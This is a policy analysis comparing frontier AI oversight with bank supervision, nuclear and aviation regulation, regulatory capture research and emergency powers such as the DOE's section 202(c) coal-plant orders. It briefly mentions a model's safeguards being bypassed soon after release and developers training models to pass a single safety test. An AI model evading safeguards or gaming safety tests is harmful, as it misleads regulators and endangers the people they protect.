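Lack of legal power was a major obstacle only at Lehman. In the savings and loan crisis, at Silicon Valley Bank and at Davis-Besse, officials had the power to intervene and at least some of the relevant information. Intervening would have done immediate and visible harm, while the harm from waiting was uncertain and would come later, often to somebody else. Officials were also slower to act because of their own past approvals, since a downgrade or a shutdown order would have suggested that their earlier judgement was wrong.

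This weakens the claim that standing powers lead to early action, but it does not favour emergency powers. In November 2021, 16 months before the run on Silicon Valley Bank, nobody could have declared an emergency there. Supervisors could have required the bank to fix its problems at that point only because they had standing powers. Permanent oversight lets officials act early, but they may still need something to make them do so.

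Automatic triggers can do this, but only if the measure behind them captures the losses that matter and regulators cannot loosen it to avoid acting, as the Board did with thrifts. But a strict rule requiring the Board to close every insolvent thrift in early 1983 would have closed some that recovered when interest rates fell.

### Why AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio

There is no agreed measure for AI that could serve the same purpose as a bank's capital ratio. Two accountants who apply the same rules to the same bank should reach nearly the same ratio. The ratio is also directly related to the losses the insurer fears, because capital is the amount a bank can lose before others have to pay.

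AI tests lack both qualities. Their results depend on the testers' skill and how long they try. Fable's safeguards, for example, held up well in long testing, yet someone found a way around them soon after release. A dangerous test result also doesn't show how much harm to expect. If the law tied a shutdown to one test score, developers would have a strong reason to train their models to pass that test, much as thrifts used accounting rules to look healthier than they were.

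A legislature could instead tie automatic steps to how a company behaves. For example, if a developer did not fix a serious fault within 60 days, the regulator would have to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so. Officials can count overdue repairs without agreeing on how safe a model is. Such a rule could have forced a decision at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors' findings about liquidity had been open since 2021. But it would also give reluctant officials a reason not to record a fault formally. The bank's supervisors did something similar for years when they raised interest-rate risk only in informal advice.

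AI also gives regulators less time to act. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting one agreement with Silicon Valley Bank. At the rate Frazier and Rozenshtein reported, six models in three months, AI developers would release about 14 models in that time. A regulator that slow would still be discussing a model after the company had replaced it. Although a government can repay depositors after closing a bank too late, it cannot take back dangerous instructions a model has already given an attacker.

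Acting in time should be easier with AI in two respects. The government does not need to find billions of dollars to stop a model, so it would not face the shortage of money that kept insolvent thrifts open. Officials can also examine a copy of a model while customers keep using the original, whereas the NRC could not inspect Davis-Besse's tubes without shutting down the reactor.

Officials could still hesitate to shut down an AI model because of the harm to customers. When the FDIC closes a bank, insured depositors can usually get their money by the next business day, often because another bank has taken over their accounts. A business that depends on a particular AI model has no such protection. Regulators might find it easier to order a shutdown if developers had to keep an older, safer model ready for those customers.

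## Whether developers would capture their regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general accused the agency of letting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running largely to save its owner money. Many economists would expect this of an agency that deals with the same companies every day, and opponents of a standing AI regulator predict that it would favour developers in the same way. Research on banking and aviation gives this prediction some support, but it also shows officials being lenient for reasons that have little to do with favours from industry.

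### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Companies lack the government's power to compel people, so they try to use it for their own benefit. According to Stigler, they want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products and official support for high prices.

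Cash is often the least attractive of these, because newcomers arrive to share it. American limits on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. Barriers to entry avoid this problem by keeping newcomers out. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had never allowed a new major airline to start.

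Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little and would have to spend time finding out about it. The companies have much more at stake, so they follow the details and give money to politicians.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter where railway journeys were short and trucks took the most business from railways, which Stigler saw as a sign of the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, cite Daniel Carpenter's argument that a legislature concerned only with safety might have set the same limits, because thinly populated states have longer railway journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Stigler's theory also fitted poorly with deregulation in the late 1970s, when the United States removed many of the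 barriers that protected airlines and trucking firms.

In the truck example, the industry using the regulation competed with the one being regulated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts something similar for AI, because teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies stand to lose business to it and could press a central regulator to hold it back. The paper also observes that large technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. An AI regulator might therefore face pressure to be too strict as well as too lenient.

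### When an agency would report what it knows

Stigler treated the government as a single seller of favours. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) separates the legislature from the agency that investigates a firm on its behalf. In the model, the agency sometimes learns the firm's secret and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide evidence but cannot invent any, so when it reports that it found nothing, the legislature cannot tell whether this is true.

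The secret in the original model is that the firm has low costs, which a utility would like to hide so that it can charge more. For a frontier developer, it could be a failed safety test. The developer would give up to the full cost of the report in return for silence. It can't safely hand over cash, however, so it has to use indirect favours, such as the prospect of a job, which cost the developer more than they are worth to the official. The agency reports truthfully if:

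reward for reporting ≥ firm's loss from the report ÷ cost to the firm of giving the official $1 of benefit

Suppose that an unfavourable report would delay a model and cost its developer $100 million, and that the developer must spend $4 to give the official $1 of benefit. The developer can then offer benefits worth at most $25 million, so the official would need a reward of at least $25 million for reporting honestly, which no government pays. The government could reduce the necessary reward by making favours harder to arrange. If each dollar of benefit cost the developer $50, a reward of $2 million would be enough. The government could also reduce the developer's loss from an unfavourable report. If the report led only to a $4 million repair, a reward of $1 million would be enough even if each dollar of benefit still cost the developer $4.

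Laffont and Tirole expect legislatures to reduce what firms can gain by capturing their regulators. A utility's regulator might let the firm keep less of what it saves by cutting costs, so that the firm has less reason to hide its true costs. This approach is hard to apply to an order blocking AI development, because such an order is meant to have large consequences. Those high stakes also complicate the argument that emergency powers are safer because they give companies fewer decisions to influence. Each decision would be worth far more to the company than a supervisor's everyday choices, although favours would be harder to arrange with more people watching.

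*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* finds that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature uninformed. The working-paper version therefore rejects the idea that regulation simply goes to the group willing to pay most. A developer wants the agency to withhold a failed test result, which the agency can do just by staying silent, while a safety campaign wants the agency to publish it.

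The model leaves out officials who believe in their agency's mission and would refuse any offer. It also leaves out cultural capture, in which an official sincerely comes to agree with the company without receiving any favour.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture sets a demanding standard of proof. An investigator must say what policy would have served the public, specifically enough that the claim could be proved wrong. The investigator must then show that actual policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and took action that plausibly caused it.

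A lenient decision or a long list of meetings between officials and lobbyists therefore proves little by itself. The first step is particularly hard for frontier AI, because experts disagree about how much risk the public should accept for earlier access to a better model. People who think Fable 5 was safe in June would see Commerce's decision to lift its order as a correction, but those who think it was dangerous might suspect that the department gave in to pressure from Anthropic.

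The book also distinguishes strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation less useful but still worth having. Opponents who argue for abolishing an AI regulator need to predict strong capture. Evidence that companies have softened some of the regulator's decisions would only justify better safeguards.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

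Regulators that oversee different firms are hard to compare, because the one that looks lenient may have healthier firms, and because firms may choose the regulator they expect to be gentlest. Researchers can avoid both problems in American banking, where federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two gave to the same banks from 1996 to 2010, on a scale from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in extreme difficulty.

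Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners were more likely to raise the ratings afterwards. The gap was widest in scores for bank management, where examiners have the most discretion. When federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

The state examiners' leniency was probably harmful. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to end up in serious trouble, and a one-standard-deviation increase in this gap was associated with about a 40 per cent higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues caution that they cannot prove the leniency caused the trouble.

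They then looked for the reason for the gap between state and federal ratings. The table shows how much the gap widened when each condition worsened by one standard deviation.

| Possible reason for leniency | Condition in the state | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the local economy | Higher unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Protecting the local economy | Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
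| Lack of money or skill | Less spending on training examiners | About 10% wider |
| Lack of money or skill | Fewer examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Capture or corruption | More corruption convictions, or weaker integrity laws | No clear effect |

The states that were most lenient with banks had the fewest examiners move into finance. We would expect the opposite if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these states had less able examiners, whom banks did not want.

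This is good evidence against the simple explanation that examiners trade favours for jobs, but it isn't conclusive. The share of examiners who moved into finance is used to measure both their skill and their temptation to do favours, and the two effects could partly cancel out. A 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal and colleagues, found that capture explained some of the differences between states, but the published version found no support for self-interest as the reason. State examiners were also more lenient with larger banks, which pay higher fees to the state agency. But larger banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so that result fits every explanation in the table.

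The finding about unemployment matters most for AI. A national regulator would have less reason to protect one state's employers, but it could have similar worries about national growth or competition with China. All three bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Officials there might hesitate to delay a leading developer even if the developer never lobbied them. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, since the industry did not cause it, but the decision would be just as lenient.

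### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, gathered about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. More officials moved to private jobs when and where regulators took more severe action, which is the opposite of what would be expected if banks hired officials as a reward for leniency.

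Lucca and colleagues suggest that officials learn complicated rules in government and then earn more by explaining them to banks. An official with this motive might favour needlessly complex rules, but would have no reason to ignore a bank's faults. Lucca and colleagues admit that overall staff flows cannot rule out favours in particular cases. A bank could still reward one helpful supervisor in a year when many others left for ordinary reasons.

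The CVs also show that regulators struggle to keep skilled staff. About 88 per cent of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. The most educated staff tended to leave earliest.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found clearer signs of capture among officials who were still in government. Senior federal employees whose basic pay reaches a certain threshold are barred from contacting their old agency on business for a year after leaving, which makes them less useful to a private employer. The study examined the pay of 22 million federal employees and found that salaries clustered suspiciously just below the threshold at 35 agencies. On average, 31 per cent of the staff in those agencies' samples held their pay down, giving up about $11,000 each. The SEC was exempt from the restriction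 until 2013, and its staff began to cluster only after the exemption ended, so the pattern is hard to explain as an accident of government pay scales.

Those agencies also had 51 per cent fewer paperwork regulations than others, and the ones they had were cheaper to follow. Capture theory predicts this, though Kalmenovitz and colleagues note that other differences between the agencies could explain it. The clusters appeared mainly at agencies with broad powers, little supervision by elected politicians and frequent contact with well-paid industries. An independent supervisor of frontier AI would have all three features.

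The two studies may be compatible. A company under investigation has good reason to hire someone who knows how investigators work, even if that person was a strict regulator. It has less reason to reward an official for writing a costly new rule. Another study, *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to their industry on days when the firms announced hiring a former regulator. Investors evidently value such hires, but the rise does not show whether they value the expertise or the connections.

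Banking may also be a poor guide to AI because it has so many employers. An examiner who angers one bank can apply to thousands of others. There are only five to ten frontier AI developers, so an official who wants to stay in the field has far fewer possible employers. A developer might welcome an official who had been tough on its competitors, but one who had pushed for strict rules on every developer could be unwelcome at all of them.

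### Supervisory power and corrupt lending

Supporters of standing powers might hope that a stronger regulator would at least keep companies honest. *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2005) tested a version of this idea with a survey of more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries. About 65 per cent of firms said corrupt bank officials were no obstacle to their business, and about 8 per cent called them a major obstacle. The paper compared these answers with the powers of each country's bank supervisors, such as replacing a bank's managers or stopping its dividends.

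Corruption in bank lending was somewhat worse where supervisors had more power, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for weak courts, ineffective government and general corruption in the country. Lending was less corrupt where laws made banks disclose accurate information, especially in countries where courts worked well.

The study relies on firms' opinions and cannot show what would happen if one country changed its law. It also concerns politicians and supervisors who steer loans towards their friends, which is closer to political misuse than to capture by banks. Still, it suggests that legislators should not assume the power to block models will make developers behave well, and that requiring developers to publish test results deserves as much attention. But disclosure probably works better in banking than it would in AI. An investor who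 reads that a bank is badly run can sell the bank's shares, while a hospital that learns another organisation's model is good at hacking hospital systems can do little about it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing managed its own unit of these employees. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the unit had roughly 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

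The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. At first Boeing meant it to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Then it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, although the software still acted on a single sensor's reading.

Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials responsible for training agreed, not knowing how powerful the software had become. When Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

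On October 29, 2018, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots but did not ground the MAX, even after estimating in December that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

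An investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, found that some of Boeing's representatives had known of safety concerns and had not passed them on to the FAA. In other cases, FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. As early as 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied to an internal Boeing survey had reported possible undue pressure.

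The overruled engineers are the best evidence of capture here, because officials who understood a problem gave way to the company. The decision about the manual is different, because the FAA could not have been lenient about a change it did not know of. The agency had full legal power to refuse the aircraft a certificate, but it lacked enough knowledge of its own to notice that Boeing's description was out of date.

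Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept the system of company representatives but required the FAA to approve each one and barred companies from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS, and face penalties for hiding it. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on important new features. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled its bolts, and accident investigators partly blamed the FAA's weak oversight of the factory.

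The independent verification organisations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would be separate from the developers, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement. But they could still miss changes in the same way. Developers constantly adjust their models, and a verifier that approved a model in March might not hear that engineers had given it new tools in April. The internal safety teams in the White House accord are closer to Boeing's unit, except that they do not even act on the government's behalf.

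### Studies of influence on AI policy

There is not yet a federal AI regulator with the power to block models, so researchers have studied companies' influence on policy instead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) predicts that companies will have a lot of influence in an industry that is so concentrated and changes so fast. It adds that large firms often present their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that rivals with different systems will struggle to comply.

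In a RAND-affiliated study from 2024, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues politicians pay attention to, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Most worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none, whereas Stigler described industries seeking regulation to keep out competitors. The interviews are evidence of what well-placed people believed before the events of 2026, but they don't measure how often the companies succeeded.

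In June 2026 Birhane, Angius and colleagues published a much larger catalogue, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

Researchers had shared 25 of the 100 articles in a private discussion forum because they concerned regulation and industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The team narrowed 24,629 search results to Reuters stories with relevant words in the title, then sampled from the 181 that remained. Two team members read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

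The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Officials moving to or from companies appeared in 24 per cent of the forum articles and 5 per cent of the Reuters stories. Neither sample can show how common these practices are, because journalists do not report most meetings between companies and officials, and an editor may prefer a scandal to a routine consultation.

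The catalogue also includes many mechanisms that would fail Carpenter and Moss's test, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining about unfair rules and breaking copyright law. A company can do all of these without changing any regulation. To measure their effect, researchers would have to compare what officials decided with what they would have decided otherwise. Birhane and colleagues do not attempt this, and state that they are not measuring the extent of capture. Their work is more useful as a checklist for someone investigating a particular decision.

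### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Companies' lobbying disclosures give firmer numbers, though they cover only part of what companies do to influence policy. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI's figure was nearly seven times its 2023 total.

Election spending is much larger. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, whose companies include the developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. They also describe tens of millions of dollars pledged to new campaign groups that promote policies friendly to the AI industry. These groups' backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

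The companies have taken different sides. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. After the midterm elections in November, the news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well. Money did not guarantee the result, but it may still have influenced legislators who wanted to avoid becoming a target. Election results do not show how many of them quietly changed a bill.

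### How money would work under each kind of regime

The companies spent this money when there was no federal AI regulator to capture, so deciding not to create one would not remove their money from politics. Without a binding law, they can spend it on preventing one. Under emergency powers, they would concentrate on the wording of the conditions that trigger them. Anthropic's objections had already helped to stall a Senate bill in July. A standing regime would also give them an agency to lobby over years of small decisions.

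Campaign money influences an agency mainly through politicians. An official with a fixed term has no election campaign to fund, but a minister who can overrule that official may belong to a party that does. The risk of capture through campaign money therefore depends more on how much control ministers have over the agency than on whether its powers are standing or emergency ones.

### The movement of staff

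A standing regime would worsen this problem because it needs more officials and puts them in closer contact with the companies. Emergency powers would avoid it only if the government kept very few experts. Under Rasser's version of emergency powers, a permanent evaluator would review every frontier model and employ much the same people as a standing supervisor. A properly funded CAISI would also employ such people under voluntary testing, and they could hope for jobs at the companies whose models they tested.

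If a regulator hired only people whom no AI company would want, its staff might not be tempted by industry jobs, but they would struggle to see through a developer's explanations. Among state bank examiners, the most lenient were those with the least training and the poorest prospects in finance.

### Dependence on what companies know

This dependence exists under every regime, and it is probably worst where the government has the least power. Under voluntary testing, a developer decides which models to show and can stop cooperating whenever it likes. A tester that publishes embarrassing results may lose access to the next model, so testers have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

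Under emergency powers, officials without regular access would depend on the developer for information about the model they may have to stop. A captured official could protect the developer by concluding that the evidence was not strong enough, and nobody outside would know that the question had come up.

A standing right of access to documents, staff and unreleased models would reduce this dependence. But legal access doesn't guarantee understanding, and the FAA's oversight of Boeing shows how little access achieves when a small office has to follow the work of a much larger company. A regulator of AI developers would need testers who could run their own experiments and notice when a model had changed.

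Daily contact could also lead those testers to adopt the company's view of acceptable risk. The banking research is of limited help here because Agarwal and colleagues compared state examiners with federal ones, and both groups spend their working lives among bankers. If that contact had made both groups too lenient, the comparison would not reveal it.

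## Whether ministers misuse powers held in reserve

A minister who can overrule a captured regulator may be tempted to use the same power for political ends. Governments have long held last-resort powers over central banks, infrastructure and electricity, and their record shows how often ministers have misused such powers. British and Australian ministers have almost never used theirs. In the United States, the Energy Department has since 2025 regularly used a power meant for wars and blackouts to keep old power plants open.

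### Britain's reserve power over interest rates

A committee of the Bank of England sets British interest rates. Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, headed "Reserve powers", lets the Treasury take over that decision:

1. The Treasury consults the Bank's governor, but does not need the governor's agreement.
2. It must be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it to act. The Act does not define that phrase.
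3. It makes an order directing the Bank on monetary policy. The order can also change the rules that govern the committee.
4. It puts the order before Parliament after making it, so the Bank may have to comply before anyone has voted.
5. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Long recesses do not count towards the 28 days, so an order made at the start of a six-week summer break could last about ten weeks without a vote.

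The Treasury appears never to have used section 19, even in the financial crisis of 2008 or the Covid pandemic. In October 2022, when mortgage rates were rising fast, Tax Research UK's blog post *The government can set interest rates in the situation we are now in* (2022) urged ministers to use it. The post argued that the trigger was open to interpretation and could cover millions of households facing bills they could not pay. Ministers were then telling interviewers that the Bank, not the government, set interest rates.

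Their answer suggests that ministers hold back partly because a minister who takes over interest rates also takes the blame for them. Ministers can also influence the Bank without using the override. According to the Bank of England's account of the 1998 Act, the chancellor appoints four of the committee's nine members, and a Treasury observer may speak at its meetings but not vote. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) lists section 19 as one of four powers the Treasury has to direct the Bank. Ministers may also have left the override unused because they seldom needed it.

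### Australia's dispute over section 11

Section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959 has a much looser trigger. The government may use it whenever it cannot resolve a policy disagreement with the central bank. The governor-general then makes an order on ministers' advice. The government must accept responsibility for the new policy and give Parliament the order and the bank's statement of its view, but Parliament does not have to approve the order.

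No Australian government has ever used its power to overrule the central bank on monetary policy, according to a Senate committee report. An independent review of the bank nevertheless recommended in 2023 that Parliament repeal the power. The reviewers argued that inflation had been higher, and economic results worse, in countries where governments had intervened in monetary policy. They also told the committee that comparable countries had no such power in their central-bank laws, although Britain does. Members of the public objected in evidence to Parliament that repeal would remove a check on unelected board members.

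The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, introduced a bill to repeal the government's power to override monetary policy. When the opposition would not support it, Chalmers offered to keep the power but "limit it to emergency circumstances and not just differences of opinion", AAP's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms* reports. The opposition did not accept, and the government instead made a deal with the Greens, a smaller party, that kept section 11, the override power, essentially as it was.

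InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation* reports that the Greens had first demanded an immediate cut in interest rates, which the government firmly refused. Ministers had a lawful way to cut rates and needed the Greens' votes, yet they left the decision to the bank. Their refusal is better evidence of restraint than decades in which nobody pressed them to use the power.

### Australia's powers over critical infrastructure

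Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is closer to the AI proposals, because it lets the government give orders to private companies. Parliament added last-resort powers in 2021 for serious cyberattacks on services such as electricity, hospitals and banks. Officials can demand information from a company and direct it to take or stop an action. In the most extreme case, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, can intervene directly in the company's computer systems.

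The home affairs minister must authorise each of these steps, and can do so only if the incident threatens serious harm to Australia's economy, society or security and no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. Before directing a company to act, the minister must also find that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident properly. The prime minister and the defence minister must also agree to any direct intervention. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

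The government has not used the strongest of these powers in any well-known case. That is weak evidence of restraint, since the powers are only a few years old and a company under cyberattack usually wants help. A frontier developer would have much more reason to resist an order to withdraw a profitable model. In 2024 Parliament also extended the powers to serious incidents other than cyberattacks.

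### An emergency power over American electricity

Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act, passed in 1935, lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run or one grid to connect to another. The secretary can do so without approval from Congress, either during a war or after determining that "an emergency exists". The law lists possible causes of an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of fuel, but also includes "other causes".

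In 2015 Congress set a 90-day limit on any order that might conflict with environmental law. The secretary can renew such an order for another 90 days, as often as the department thinks the emergency requires.

For decades officials used the power sparingly. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a count of 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War. Its own list has 16 events from 2000 to 2024, mostly storms and heatwaves, and another 23 between May 2025 and October 1, 2026. Some orders were very short. In September 2023, the department let certain Texas plants exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

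The new use began with the J.H. Campbell plant, a coal-fired power station in Michigan that was due to close on May 31, 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacements. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan after finding that the new sources would more than replace the lost electricity. About a week before the closure, the department ordered the plant to stay open. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices.

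*The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, identifies this as the first time the department had used section 202(c) without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. The department then did the same at six more plants, in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 53 numbered orders up to November 30. Of these, 23 keep the seven retiring plants available, and almost all the others answered requests from utilities or grid operators, usually during a heatwave or winter storm. The department therefore still uses the power mostly for its original purpose, and counting all the orders would exaggerate the change. But the retirement orders typically last about 90 days each, while many of the weather orders last less than a week.

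The department had issued a long series of renewals before, letting two coal units in Virginia keep running from June 2017 to March 2019 while a utility built a transmission line. In that case, someone had requested the order, and the need for it would end when the line was finished. The Campbell orders have no such end point. The seventh runs until February 12, 2027, which will bring the total to almost 21 months, about as long as in Virginia.

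### What the orders cost

Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* that Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open. In May the company's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million, according to Inside Climate News. The lower figure covers a shorter period and presumably deducts what the plant earned from selling electricity.

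The Sierra Club, an environmental group that challenged the Campbell order in court, puts the cost of all such orders at more than $600 million, over half of it from Campbell. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*, also quotes environmental groups' estimate that Campbell costs Midwestern families more than $600,000 a day. A separate analysis by IEEFA, an energy research institute, found at least $300 million in extra costs by mid-May 2026, rising by more than $30 million a month. At that rate, the total would have reached about $480 million by mid-November.

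Whichever figure is right, electricity customers are likely to pay most of it. The department can renew an order without finding the money in its own budget.

### The department's case for keeping the plants

The Energy Department argues that the country is closing power plants just as demand is rising. In July 2025 it projected that demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it from data centres. It estimated that supply falls short for 8.1 hours a year today, and that by 2030 this would rise to 817 hours if more plants retire, or about 270 if fewer do.

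If these estimates are right, keeping more plants open would prevent about two-thirds of the shortfall, but the remainder would still be more than 30 times today's shortfall. The department's report also cautions that grid operators would not let such a shortfall happen in practice, because they would not serve so many new data centres without enough electricity.

Some people responsible for the grid agree with the department. PJM runs the grid in Pennsylvania and all or part of a dozen other states. It issued a supportive statement after the order for Pennsylvania's Eddystone plant. A coalition of states led by West Virginia asked the courts to restore the department's authority "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

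But a shortage forecast for 2030 gives states and utilities time to plan. The department's own 1981 rules tell utilities to solve long-term problems themselves. The orders also suit President Trump's policy of reviving the coal industry, for which the administration announced nearly $700 million of support in June.

It is hard to prove that the department acted to reward political allies. IEEFA found that the coal plants under emergency orders burned less than 1 per cent of the coal used for American electricity, so the mining industry gained little. An official could sincerely believe that the grid needs these plants and also welcome the political benefit. The case that the department exceeded its legal authority is much stronger, because a court has ruled that it did.

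### The courts' response

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit set aside the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The court held that section 202(c) applies only when inadequate supply creates a risk of substantial harm that requires the department itself to act immediately. The judges read the section as essentially a last resort because states normally decide which plants open and close, and two neighbouring provisions of the Act give states and utilities other ways to prevent shortages. They warned that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions", as Howland (2026) reports in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

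By then the order had been expired for about a year, and the department had replaced it several times. On the day of the ruling, the department issued another order for the plant in Washington state. By November 30 it had issued new orders for all seven plants, including Campbell. It said it disagreed with the judges and asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that the court refused in early December. The department could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

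Court review was less useful here because each short order expired long before the judges could rule on it, and the department could issue another while they deliberated.

Consumers Energy, which received the order, had little reason to fight it. It joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs from customers, and left the challenge to three states and a group of environmental organisations. An AI developer would have more to lose from an order to stop selling a model, but it might still prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

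### Emergencies that last for decades

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has had a similar history. Congress passed it partly because earlier presidents had left emergencies in force for decades. A president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the Act itself sets few limits, though the other laws that a declaration triggers often have their own conditions.

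An emergency declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end one by a vote of both houses, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such votes to overrule the executive. Since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and Congress did not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

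Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. By the mid-2020s, more than 40 national emergencies were in force. Most of them support economic sanctions that few members of Congress oppose, so how long they last does not prove misuse. But presidents now use emergency declarations as the ordinary legal basis for sanctions.

### Why some powers stayed unused

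| Power | Trigger | Legislature's approval | When it lapses | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 19, Britain | "Extreme economic circumstances" | Both Houses within 28 days | After 28 days without approval | Apparently none |
| Section 11, Australia | A disagreement that the government and the bank cannot settle | Not needed | No automatic expiry | None |
| Infrastructure powers, Australia | A serious incident that no other regulatory system can handle | Not needed | Within 20 days | No well-known use of the strongest powers |
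| Section 202(c), United States | An emergency, as determined by the energy secretary | Not needed | Often after 90 days, but the secretary can renew | 23 orders for retiring plants in 2026 up to November 30 |
| National Emergencies Act, United States | A president's declaration | Not needed | After a year, but the president can renew | More than 40 emergencies in force by the mid-2020s |

Clear wording does not explain the pattern. "Extreme economic circumstances" is at least as vague as the wording of section 202(c), and section 11 does not require an emergency. The wording of section 202(c) mattered later, when it gave the judges in the Campbell case a limit to enforce.

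The need for a vote in Parliament may deter British ministers from using section 19. A British government usually controls the House of Commons, but the House of Lords, where no party has a majority, would also have to approve the order. Australian ministers need no such vote, yet they have never used section 11 either.

Automatic expiry had little effect in the two American cases because the official who issued each order could also renew it. Under section 19, by contrast, the Treasury needs Parliament's approval to extend an order beyond the first period.

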